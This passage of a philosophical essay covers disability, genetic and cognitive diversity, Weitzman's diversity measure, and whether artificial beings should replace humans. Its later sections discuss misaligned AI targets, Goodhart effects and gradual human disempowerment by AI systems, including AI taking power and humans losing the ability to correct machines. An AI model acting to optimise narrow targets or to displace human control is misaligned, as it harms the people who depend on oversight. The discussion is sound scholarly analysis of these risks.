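Garland-Thomson argues that disability is a resource in three ways. It is a narrative resource because it gives people stories that help them understand themselves and one another. It is a source of knowledge because people with unusual bodies experience the world differently, as Helen Keller did. And it is an ethical resource because it encourages solidarity and teaches people to accept what they did not choose or plan. Her later collection, *The Disability Rights Critique of Technologies that Eliminate Human Genetic Variation* (2023), brings together criticisms of human gene editing and prenatal testing.

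Garland-Thomson's hardest example is Emily Rapp, whose son Ronan had Tay-Sachs, a fatal disease. Rapp loved him intensely, and Garland-Thomson thinks such love shows that parents can value a child without any promise of a future. But Rapp has said that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known he had the disease. Her love for Ronan, like the love of Parfit's fourteen-year-old mother for her child, is an excellent reason to cherish him, but it doesn't show that we should want more children to have Tay-Sachs.

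Zahid (2016), in *A Defense of "The Case for Conserving Disability"*, is sympathetic but doubts that we need disability to get these benefits. A temporary illness can also teach people about themselves, and many other experiences build solidarity. Zahid thinks the argument for conserving disability works only if nothing else could provide them. That standard is too demanding, because a town with two wells has a good reason to keep both. But the second well does affect how much the town should sacrifice to keep the first.

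How much of a sacrifice this would be depends on whether disability makes people worse off. Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* that physical disability makes people different but does not in itself make them worse off. She distinguishes local from overall quality of life. Getting up at six to exercise makes life worse at the time but can make it better overall. Similarly, disability makes some parts of life harder but can improve others enough to make up for it. Barnes quotes the writer Rebecca Atkinson, who was slowly going blind but was inclined to refuse a cure because she found that "what you lose in one place you gain elsewhere".

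Critics might say that Atkinson has lowered her expectations, as people in oppressive circumstances often do. Barnes replies that we distrust the contentment of oppressed people because we already know that someone is wronging them. To dismiss disabled people's reports in the same way, we would have to assume that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. She accepts that their reports could be mistaken, but considers them much better evidence than the guesses of people who have never been disabled. This seems right, but reports from people who value their disability don't show how often others with the same disability are worse off.

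Barnes thinks causing disability can be wrong even if disability is just a difference. A parent who refuses to vaccinate a child against polio does wrong, because parents must protect their children from serious local harms even if compensating benefits might follow. But she thinks this duty applies only to a particular child. Parents who reject an embryo because it would become a disabled child aren't protecting anyone, since that child will never exist. Barnes thinks abortion may be permissible for any reason, but that parents who choose it to avoid having a disabled child express a false and disparaging view of disability and deserve blame.

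McMahan objects that if each disability were neutral, having all of them together would be neutral too, and it clearly isn't. Barnes answers that features can be harmless separately and disastrous in combination. She is right about the logic, but the paper *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* describes a more modest opposing view, that a person is *likely* to be worse off with a disability than without one. Barnes had already replied to a version of this in 2009, saying that averages describe what happened to other people and may reflect discrimination. The point about discrimination is important, but would-be parents choosing between embryos know almost nothing else about the people those embryos would become, so they can hardly ignore averages altogether.

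In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), Barnes develops her answer to the charge that her view would permit people to cause disability and forbid them to remove it. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu remain unconvinced, and in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* Barnes says they have badly misunderstood her. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* also argues against her position. If Barnes is right, society can enjoy the benefits Garland-Thomson describes without making disabled people worse off, but if she is wrong, some people have worse lives while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

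### Would we add variety to a world that lacked it?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who also warned about post-persons, thinks it is easy to overrate the variety we already have. Sparrow (2015), in *Imposing Genetic Diversity*, uses the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect a bias towards the status quo. If we think it would be bad to lose something, we should ask whether we would want to introduce it in a world without it. Sparrow tries this with three imaginary worlds:

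| Scenario | The uniform world | The plan to add variety |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing disability | After a mysterious event in 2050, almost no children have congenital conditions such as Down syndrome or cystic fibrosis | Bioethicists put a chemical in the water to restore the old rates |
| Imposing variation | By 2131 every child for a century has been a healthy, cheerful clone with an IQ of 160 | Rebels substitute varied embryos, which would have good lives but mostly not the best possible ones |
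| The genetic scapegoat | Everyone has perfect health, but people are less happy because nobody needs their care or makes them feel fortunate | The government creates a few severely disabled people, whose lives would be barely worth living |

Like the choices in Parfit's cases, each plan changes who comes into existence and so harms nobody in particular. But Sparrow still finds the third plan repugnant, because the government would create people with bad lives as a means to other people's happiness. He thinks all three plans have the same structure, so we should be very wary of the first two as well. And if we wouldn't impose diversity for its benefits, those benefits give us little reason to restrict genetic selection in order to conserve diversity.

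The second scenario is aimed at Savulescu. Sparrow thinks Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence would lead all parents in the same environment to choose the same ideal embryo, yet Savulescu has said that a world full of clones would be "boring". Savulescu has since clarified that several embryos may be equally good, so parents could follow his principle and still have quite different children.

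The scenarios are less alike than Sparrow suggests. A red-haired, musical and slightly moody child who will have a long and happy life is hardly a scapegoat, even if the rebels chose the embryo to make the world more interesting. Parents sometimes have a second child partly to give the first company, and few of us think they are using the second child wrongly. The third plan seems repugnant because the lives would be so bad. *Valuable and Valueless Diversity*, a reply to Sparrow, also argues that a better account of why diversity matters would have less troubling implications. Sparrow's argument remains powerful against anyone who wants to preserve conditions that make life very hard for the people who have them.

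Garland-Thomson might reject the test, since she wants to conserve what history has produced, as people conserve old buildings, rather than manufacture more of it. Sparrow has some sympathy for this view but thinks it reflects the bias he is trying to correct. He adds that midwifery, diet and public health have already shaped the present rate of disability. Cohen's conservatism partly supports her view, because it openly favours existing things that have value. But it protects particular things, and the rate of cystic fibrosis is not a particular thing. A Deaf community with its own sign language and history is much more like Cohen's church, so conservatives have a better reason to protect that community than to protect the rate of a condition.

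Sparrow accepts that parents' freedom to choose could preserve diversity if enough parents resist pressure to have "perfect" children. States that forcibly sterilised disabled people denied them that freedom, and we can condemn those sterilisations without deciding what diversity is worth.

### Genetic variety as insurance

Suppose a new disease kills everyone with one of ten genetic types and spares the rest, and we can't know in advance which type. If the population contains all ten types in equal numbers, one person in ten will die. If everyone has the same type, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 10 per cent chance that everybody does. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the uniform population can be lost all at once, as can copies of a single digital mind.

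Real populations gain more than this from variety, because germs evolve. A germ that evolves to evade the most common immune defences can spread quickly through people who share them, while people with rarer defences slow it down. Variety also helps a species adapt to a new climate or diet. Natural selection can spread a useful gene variant only if somebody already has it, and people in a thousand years may need a variant that is useless today.

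The sickle-cell gene shows that genetic diversity can both help and harm people. Children who inherit the variant from one parent are considerably protected against severe malaria. Those who inherit it from both parents have sickle-cell disease, in which stiff, curved red blood cells block small vessels, causing great pain and, without treatment, often an early death. Natural selection keeps the variant common where malaria is common, because people with one copy are the most likely to survive and have children there.

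Suppose malaria kills a fraction *s* of children with no copy of the variant before they can have children of their own. Sickle-cell disease kills a fraction *t* of those with two copies, and children with one copy are safe from both. The variant will settle at a frequency of *s*/(*s* + *t*). If *s* = 0.15 and *t* = 1, as might happen in a place without modern medicine, the variant makes up about 13 per cent of all copies of the gene.

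| Copies of the variant | Share of children | Share who die young | Deaths per 100 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 15% | 11.3 |
| One | 22.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Two | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7 |

In total, 13 children in 100 die young, compared with 15 if nobody had the variant. The population is better off with it, but the variant that protects other children harms those with two copies. They are something like Sparrow's scapegoats, though nobody intended it. Where there is no malaria, the variant does only harm. The example therefore supports keeping some variants in some places, but it gives no reason to think that every inherited disease has a benefit.

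Philosophers disagree about whether genetic engineering would threaten this insurance. A common worry is that it would create a biological monoculture, leaving us more vulnerable to disease. In *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, Powell (2010) concludes that genetic engineering would have a negligible effect on genetic diversity and is more likely to help our species survive than to endanger it. This is plausible for the near future, because parents would alter only a few of some 20,000 genes, different parents would want different things, and many would have no access to the technology.

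Chris Gyngell is more cautious. According to Sparrow, he argued in 2012 that we might have to restrict access to genetic enhancement so that at least some of our descendants could flourish under as wide a range of conditions as possible. He and Powell could both be right, since a technology that does little damage now might do more if nearly everyone eventually chose the same variants. Even then, the restrictions might be unnecessary, because scientists can store gene sequences and could put a lost variant back into embryos. That would be quick enough to respond to a slow change in the climate, but not to a plague that killed most people within a year.

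Sparrow thinks arguments about the good of the species face the same difficulty as his thought experiments, because they would require some children to have worse lives for everyone else's benefit. The insurance argument is also a weaker reason not to replace humans than it might seem. Machines can't catch malaria, so a world run by machines wouldn't need our immune systems. However, machines that share software can share its faults. A civilisation of both humans and machines would be harder to wipe out than one of only humans or only machines, because few germs or computer viruses would harm both. That is a reason to keep enough humans to carry on without the machines, but it doesn't establish how many different kinds of human we need.

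### Do varied groups solve problems better?

In 2004 the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a theorem and a simulation suggesting that a varied group of problem solvers could beat a group of the best ones. People often summarise their result as "diversity trumps ability".

For example, suppose a problem has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Each solver starts from some answer and moves to a better one if they can see it. When one solver gets stuck, another continues from that answer.

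| Solver | Starting at A | Starting at B | Starting at C | Starting at D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | D | D | stuck at C | D | 3.75 |
| Pat | C | C | stuck at C | D | 3.25 |
| Quinn | stuck at A | stuck at B | D | D | 2.75 |

Two experts who think alike do no better than one, because both get stuck at C. Pat and Quinn each do worse alone than an expert, but together they always reach D. If they start at A, Pat gets to C and Quinn gets from there to D.

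The theorem generalises this. It assumes that:

1. solvers never move to a worse answer, and stop once they can't improve on the one they have;
2. no solver reaches the best answer from every starting point;
3. whenever the current answer isn't the best, some solver can improve on it;
4. one solver has a higher average score than any other.

Hong and Page then draw a large pool of solvers at random, with every type having some chance of selection. They prove that, with probability one, there is a pool size and a group size at which a random group does better than a group of the pool's best members. In a large enough pool, the top solver appears many times, so the best group is all copies of that solver, and they get stuck in the same places. A large random group will almost certainly contain someone who can help at each sticking point.

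In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, and moves clockwise by one of those steps whenever it leads to a higher value. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that the members of a group take turns, and the group stops only when nobody can find a better point. Groups of the ten best solvers averaged about 92.6, while groups of ten random solvers averaged about 94.5.

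The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results in 2014. She found that the theorem was false as printed and needed a further assumption. She argued that the corrected theorem was trivial, because its third assumption guarantees that someone can always help when the group gets stuck, while the experts are all identical. She thought the simulation showed only that adding randomness can improve a search, which computer scientists already knew, and she objected to using such mathematics to draw conclusions about groups of people.

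Thompson is right that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, so it doesn't prove that a diverse committee beats an expert one. The simulation is more interesting. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer replies that random groups succeed because their members search differently, and that random selection is only one way to form such a group. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes two effects behind the result. Members of a diverse group explore in more directions and are less likely to all get stuck at the same time, while the best individuals tend to resemble one another because similar strategies suit the same problem.

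Both effects depend on the problem. Random groups differ more than expert groups when there are many possible strategies and when the landscape of answers is rugged, meaning that good answers are scattered among bad ones. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that experts could do better on smoother landscapes, where a method that works in one place tends to work elsewhere. Many human problems are of this second kind. For example, a patient who needs heart surgery is better off with ten cardiac surgeons than with ten people with random skills.

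Experiments with people have given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. The paper's own simulations also found conditions that favoured ability over diversity. Groups may also benefit from considering several solutions for a while before settling on one, as *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues.

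The remaining claim is fairly modest. On hard problems, it helps to include competent people who make different mistakes, provided the group can recognise a better answer when somebody finds one. These people have to differ in how they think. Differences in sex, culture or disability may lead people to think differently, as Garland-Thomson expects when she calls disability a source of knowledge, but we can't learn from the model how often this happens.

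The model also doesn't depend on the solvers being human. If humans and machines get stuck in different places, a machine should benefit from human colleagues even if they are much less able, just as Pat benefits from Quinn. But designers could build a machine that thinks like Quinn, and it might cost less to run than a person. Humans would then be useful only where their ways of thinking were still hard to copy.

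### Shiller's replies

People who want to keep humanity for diversity's sake sometimes compare us to gorillas or blue whales, which we would not wipe out merely to make room for creatures with better lives. Shiller agrees that filling the Earth with identical artificial beings would be a loss, however happy they were. But he gives four replies to the claim that we must therefore keep humans.

His first point is that the same resources could support more variety if we spent them on artificial beings rather than humans. Humans share a body plan and much of their psychology, whereas designers could make minds with very different forms and interests. But designers might instead copy a single tested mind to save money or reduce risk, and AI use may already be making human writing and ideas more alike.

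Second, Shiller points out that humanity has greatly damaged natural diversity, and that an artificial population could leave much of the planet to recover. This is a good objection to the way we live now, but a smaller human population could also leave room for other species. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his suggestion that we should eradicate all animal life.

Third, he draws on Sparrow to suggest that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to make the world more diverse. Ordinary parents have children for other reasons, so the objection would apply much more clearly to a government that bred humans for the sake of diversity.

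That is a problem for his last reply, which is that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. These people would exist for the sake of diversity, with lives that Shiller considers much worse than those of their artificial neighbours. Still, many people who value diversity would find the token population hard to dismiss. Baum and Owe quote Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not necessarily better than an angel and a stone. If what matters is having both kinds of being, a small number of humans would be enough.

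A token population might preserve our species, but it would keep much less human variety than Shiller suggests. Preserving that variety would take many more people, partly because small populations lose gene variants by chance. In a standard model, a community of *N* breeding adults keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(2*N*) of its genetic diversity each generation. Fifty adults would keep only about 37 per cent after a hundred generations, while 5,000 would keep 99 per cent. A few villages also couldn't sustain the thousands of languages spoken today.

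### Measuring what would be lost

The economist Martin Weitzman developed a measure that makes this disagreement more precise. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, derives the diversity of a whole collection from the differences between pairs of its members. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between two kinds *i* and *j*, the distance from *i* to a collection is its distance from its closest relative there. The diversity *V* of a collection *S* is then:

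*V*(*S*) = the maximum, over all *i* in *S*, of [*V*(*S* without *i*) + *d*(*i*, *S* without *i*)]

To measure a collection's diversity, we remove one kind at a time until one remains, and add up how far each removed kind is from its closest remaining relative. We choose the order of removal that gives the highest total. A single kind has a fixed starting value, which we can set at zero here because it is the same for every collection.

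Suppose two human groups are at a distance of 1 from each other, and an artificial kind is at a distance of 10 from both. If we remove one human group first, we add 1, its distance from its closest relative, the other human group. The remaining human group and the artificial kind are 10 apart, so the total is 11. Removing the artificial kind first also gives 10 + 1 = 11. Three artificial kinds at a distance of 10 from one another score 10 + 10 = 20.

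| Population | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Two human groups | 1 |
| Two human groups and one artificial kind | 11 |
| Three artificial kinds | 20 |
| One human group and two artificial kinds | 20 |
| One human group and three artificial kinds | 30 |
| Two human groups and three artificial kinds | 31 |

If we care only about distance, these figures support Shiller. Replacing both human groups with new artificial kinds raises the score from 11 to 20. When there is room for everyone, adding one human group to the three artificial kinds raises the score by 10, but adding a second raises it by only 1. The measure also ignores the size of each group, so a village counts as much as a billion people. It therefore favours something very like his token population.

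Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, gets a similarly surprising result when he applies the measure to the world's fifteen species of crane, using differences in their DNA. The only wild flock of whooping cranes had about 150 birds, while sandhill cranes were abundant. Yet by this measure, a small improvement in the sandhill's chance of survival was worth more than twice as much as the same improvement in the whooping crane's, because the whooping crane has several close relatives and the sandhill has none. A small human culture with many similar neighbours would be in the whooping crane's position, and people who objected to Levy's assimilation machine would probably object to this ranking too.

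Defenders of humanity could question the distances. If the three artificial kinds were slight variations on one design, at a distance of 0.5 from one another, they would score only 1 and the humans would be the most distinctive beings. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between a person and a machine, which has no DNA. An AI that learned from human writing may be close to us in its ideas but very far in its construction. Weitzman thinks critics who dislike his distances should propose better ones, but there is no agreed scale for minds. Still, if designers can make minds as varied as Shiller expects, no reasonable scale will rank the differences among humans as the largest.

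Weitzman is happy to add other values to distance. He suspects that when people say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity, they often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Someone could similarly give each human group an extra value *h* for its history or origin. Suppose there is room for only three kinds. Three artificial kinds score 20, while one human group and two artificial kinds score 20 + *h*, so any positive *h* is enough to save one human group. Two human groups and one artificial kind score 11 + 2*h*, which is higher than 20 + *h* only if *h* is more than 9. Keeping the second human group is therefore justified only if its history or origin matters almost as much as the distance between a human and a machine.

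## Models of what is lost when efficiency or safety is the only aim

Weitzman could include a group's history in his measure because he chose what to count. In a contest for land, energy and customers, nobody makes that choice, and those who grow fastest end up with most of the resources, whatever their lives are like. Valuable things can be lost in a similar way when governments and companies pursue one measurable aim and ignore everything else. Simple models help show how large these losses could be, though the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

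### Competition that nobody steers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against the "Panglossian" view that we can trust evolution to keep improving life because it has done so until now. Suppose life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before intelligent life evolved. We would still find ourselves on one of the planets where life survived, so we can infer little about our prospects from our past success.

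Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" describes two ways progress could go wrong. In "Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded people stop doing their own arithmetic because they can rent a module that does it better, then rent modules for language and finally for running their lives. Those who keep all their faculties are like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals outcompete them. The result might be a highly advanced economy with no conscious beings in it. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks.

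Bostrom doesn't mind if machines replace biological humans, provided they are conscious and their welfare matters. He therefore shares much of Shiller's outlook, but he sees no reason to expect competition to produce Shiller's wise and happy successors. Humour, music and dancing may have survived among humans partly because they signalled health and intelligence to mates and allies. Uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, so they might not need such signals.

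Bostrom calls beings that remain conscious and do some things for their own sake "eudaemonic agents". Suppose their population and wealth grow by 1 per cent per period, while those of agents that only work start at 1 per cent of the total and grow by 2 per cent per period.

| Periods | Share held by the type that only works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 250 | 11% |
| 500 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

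The change is easy to overlook for the first hundred periods. A smaller advantage only delays it. If the growth rates were 1 and 1.1 per cent, the workers would need about 4,600 periods, instead of about 470, to reach half the total. However, the model assumes the advantage is permanent. If rest and play made people more inventive, eudaemonic agents might grow just as fast.

Being outcompeted can mean two things. If everyone can grow, the eudaemonic agents have about 21,000 times their starting amount after 1,000 periods, although their share is tiny. If the total is fixed, they have lost more than 99 per cent of what they had. Bostrom considers even the first outcome a disaster, because the workers use resources that could have supported much better lives. Someone who only wants humanity and its cultures to continue could be satisfied with it.

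### One authority to change the rules

Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent ruthless types from appearing, since some people alive today would copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. He would rather change what competition rewards, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic agents. In the example, if a government transferred 0.5 per cent of the workers' wealth to the eudaemonic agents each period, the eudaemonic share would settle at about half instead of falling towards zero.

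However, this society would grow by only about 1.5 per cent per period. A rival that started at the same size, but contained only workers and had no such tax, would be about 150 times as large as this society after 1,000 periods. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance, and it might leave most people's lives alone.

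Bostrom also explains why private generosity might not be enough. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else. This is a good argument for coordination, but a singleton that could hold off competition forever could also block reform, which is what Caplan fears about world government. Bostrom admits that we don't know whether competition would turn out so badly, and says that what policies to promote now is a separate question.

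### Hanson's more favourable view

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of uploaded minds, or "ems", that is quite like All-Work-And-No-Fun, but he is much less troubled by it. Most ems work most of the time for wages close to subsistence, and most are temporary copies that will be deleted after a short task. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson imagines that each of 1,000 original people might have billions or even trillions of copies, and that the economy would double at least every month instead of every 15 years. Doubling monthly would make it about 17 million times larger after two years.

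Hanson notes that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If Caplan is right, Hanson's world would be closer to Bostrom's nightmare than Hanson expects. In another Econlib post, however, Caplan calls Hanson's scenario "very bright" because biological humans would become immensely prosperous.

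The ems' own lives are harder to judge. A blog review of the book, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), points out that wages 50 per cent above subsistence are very different from wages 1 per cent above it. It adds that ems might be rich by our standards but have high living expenses. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns against projecting our feelings onto such workers. You might be miserable if you never saw your family again, but an em that loved its job might not be.

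A world of cheerful workaholics could therefore be very good if welfare is pleasure, but their cheerfulness isn't enough if a good life also needs friendship, play and some choice about what to do. Another reviewer of *The Age of Em* complains that efficiency takes priority in it "at the expense of all else", and argues that technology can only be a means to an end. Hanson's ems at least keep whole human minds, whereas the Mindless Outsourcers would appear only once people could take such minds apart.

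### Aiming at one target

A society can also lose what it values without competition. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

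Suppose a government divides ten units of resources between safety and freedom, and the value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split gives √5 + √5, or about 4.47. A government that cares only about safety spends all ten units on it and gets √10, or about 3.16, which is 29 per cent less.

More safety can still be an improvement. A country with two units of safety and eight of freedom scores 4.24, and moving to five of each raises the score to 4.47. After that, each further unit of safety lowers the score because the lost freedom outweighs the gain, though officials who look only at the safety figures will still see progress. With more than eight units of safety, the country is worse off than when it started.

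The figure of 29 per cent comes from the square root, which makes the first unit of each good worth more than the tenth. Other formulas give very different results:

| Value of *s* units of safety and *f* of freedom | Even split | Everything on safety | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* + √*f* | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% lower |
| *s* + *f* | 10 | 10 | none |
| *s*² + *f*² | 50 | 100 | twice as high |
| √(*s* × *f*) | 5 | 0 | nothing left |

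In the last row, safety and freedom are each worthless without the other. The result also depends on the weights. If we keep the square roots but count safety three times as heavily, the best split is nine units for safety and one for freedom, and ignoring freedom loses only about 5 per cent of the value. So we can't use the example to decide how much freedom to give up. But it does show that people who favour safety alone would have to believe either that freedom has hardly any value or that the first bit of it is worth no more than the last.

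Rising costs can have the same effect as diminishing value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth supposes that we value happiness and beauty equally and add them up, but that each becomes more expensive as we get more of it. The best affordable result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone gets 4.25 of it and no beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. Suppose several goods compete for limited resources, and a machine's target includes only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state that maximises its target, every good left out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could give up a little of that good to get more of something in the target. They compare this with King Midas, who forgot to mention that he still needed food. They also give the example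 of a website whose owners value advertising revenue, good discussions, varied content and the well-being of its community, but whose software aims only at the first two. In their simulation, the total value rises at first and then falls.

They also show that under certain conditions the harm can be as large as you like. Neth objects that this is true only if the neglected goods can fall very low. In the example of happiness and beauty, a society that starts with two of each ends up slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4, because beauty can't fall below zero. A society that starts with three of each ends up worse off. This helps explain the appeal of constitutional rights, which set a minimum for goods that a government might otherwise neglect. In the square-root example, guaranteeing one unit of freedom reduces the loss from 29 to 11 per cent.

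Even a target that covers the right goods may measure them badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. A higher score remains a fairly good sign if the errors are rarely large, but if a few are enormous, the highest-scoring options may mostly be those with the biggest errors. Their rule of thumb for this second case is that selecting less than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive, even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

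One remedy is to optimize less strongly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses "quantilization", which roughly means picking at random from the better options in a trusted range instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that people revise the target regularly as they see what is going wrong. Revising the target works only while people can still change what the machine is doing, so it would be hard to do after an irreversible handover.

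### Survival multiplied by quality

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a similar trade-off for the whole future in their "Better Futures" essays. The model in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the chance that we survive this century by the quality of the future if we do. Quality is the future's value as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve. Surviving means avoiding extinction and anything else, such as permanent disempowerment, that would make the future nearly worthless.

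MacAskill puts the chance of survival above 80 per cent and the quality of the future, if we survive, below 10 per cent of the best possible. He expects quality to be low because an excellent future is a narrow target, and later generations may not aim at it. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best possible. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. Improving quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival.

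An extra percentage point of quality is worth more than an extra point of survival whenever survival is higher than quality. The first two rows below use numbers from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), and the third describes a more dangerous world. The gains are in percentage points of the best future's value.

| Survival | Quality | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of quality |
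|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The model also limits how much of the future's quality is worth giving up for safety. A surveillance system that raised the chance of survival from 80 to 95 per cent would be worth having only if at least 84 per cent of that quality remained. Even a system that removed all risk could not justify losing more than a fifth. But if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true and our chance of survival without such a system is only 20 per cent, a perfect system could justify losing four-fifths. Someone who cared only about survival would accept it however much quality was lost, as long as the future was still worth something.

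People who want to put survival first can accept all this arithmetic but think that improving quality is too hard, which MacAskill considers the best argument against his view. If the same effort could raise survival from 80 to 90 per cent or quality from 10 to 11 per cent, raising survival would be slightly better, because multiplying survival by quality would give 9 per cent rather than 8.8. The supplement's guess is that work on quality is between 10 and 100 times more neglected but also between 10 and 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel.

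Timing may favour survival as well. A reader of the Forethought newsletter argues that if the danger is greatest in the next few years, we should deal with it first and work on quality later. People can't improve anything once they are extinct. But some chances to improve quality may disappear early too, for example if a small group uses AI to take power permanently. MacAskill also accepts in his essay that our special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival.

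The supplement adds a consideration on the other side. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with quality at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with quality at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, we are probably in the badly run world, and the expected quality of the future we saved falls from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent. A very bad world might have negative quality, and survival would then make matters worse. One contributor to *Discussion Thread*, part of an online debate about these priorities, fears that the future could be this bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock.

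MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than choosing an ideal future now. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and major decisions are still open. Moral disagreement would then be a safeguard against leaving something important out of the target.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition and bad targets combine to push people aside without any AI seizing power. The paper starts by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems need people, which is easy to miss because it has always been true.

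About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and grant them political rights. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers to spread them. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and spread the ideas, institutions will lose these reasons to look after us. Companies that gain an edge by handing decisions to AI will also have more money to influence laws and public opinion.

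Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that resemble Bostrom's two kinds of defeat. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

The main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that humans would still own the capital. Unless AIs were paid, all the income would go to human owners, and if AIs were paid, governments could tax them. Truthful AI advisers would warn people of the danger. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing power, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The author therefore expects that, if AI is aligned, a few people will end up with power, which would be bad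 for everyone else but would not disempower all humans. Like Alexander, the author thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good.

The reply is a strong argument that somebody would stay in charge, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, relies on politics to protect them, on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can restrain an AI that doesn't care about humans only while it depends on humans enough or would lose enough from a conflict with them. Once neither is true, protection for people who own nothing depends on the aims of whoever enforces the rules.

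Personal AI advisers may not restore the balance either. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by one of the original paper's authors, observes that states and corporations would have advisers too, and could afford better ones. Today, a clever person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human thinking, but a cheap AI might have no such chance against an expensive one.

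In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that such scenarios leave out resistance. In them, each loss of human influence leads to further losses, and society slides towards catastrophe. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, perhaps long before AI can replace them. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect it to end well, since resistance is likely to work best while employers and armies still need people.

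### Superhuman at what?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks people concede too much to efficiency before any of these models is applied. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she objects to calling AI systems "superhuman" for solving problems faster or more accurately than we do. At a conference in 2023, she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could be more than human just by being quicker. If speed were enough, being human would have to consist mainly in solving problems quickly, and most of what we care about in one another would be irrelevant to it.

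Vallor also claimed that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI. AI systems can do far more now than when she wrote, and her confidence that they feel nothing is hard to justify for every future machine. Bengio could reply that a machine needn't have empathy to be dangerous, so "superhuman" is a fair description of the abilities that worry him. But Vallor's objection still applies to anyone who concludes that a being is better because it is better at the work. The Mindless Outsourcers, for example, would be superhuman at all economically valuable work, but there would be nobody among them to benefit.

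## Experiments on moral conduct and on sameness

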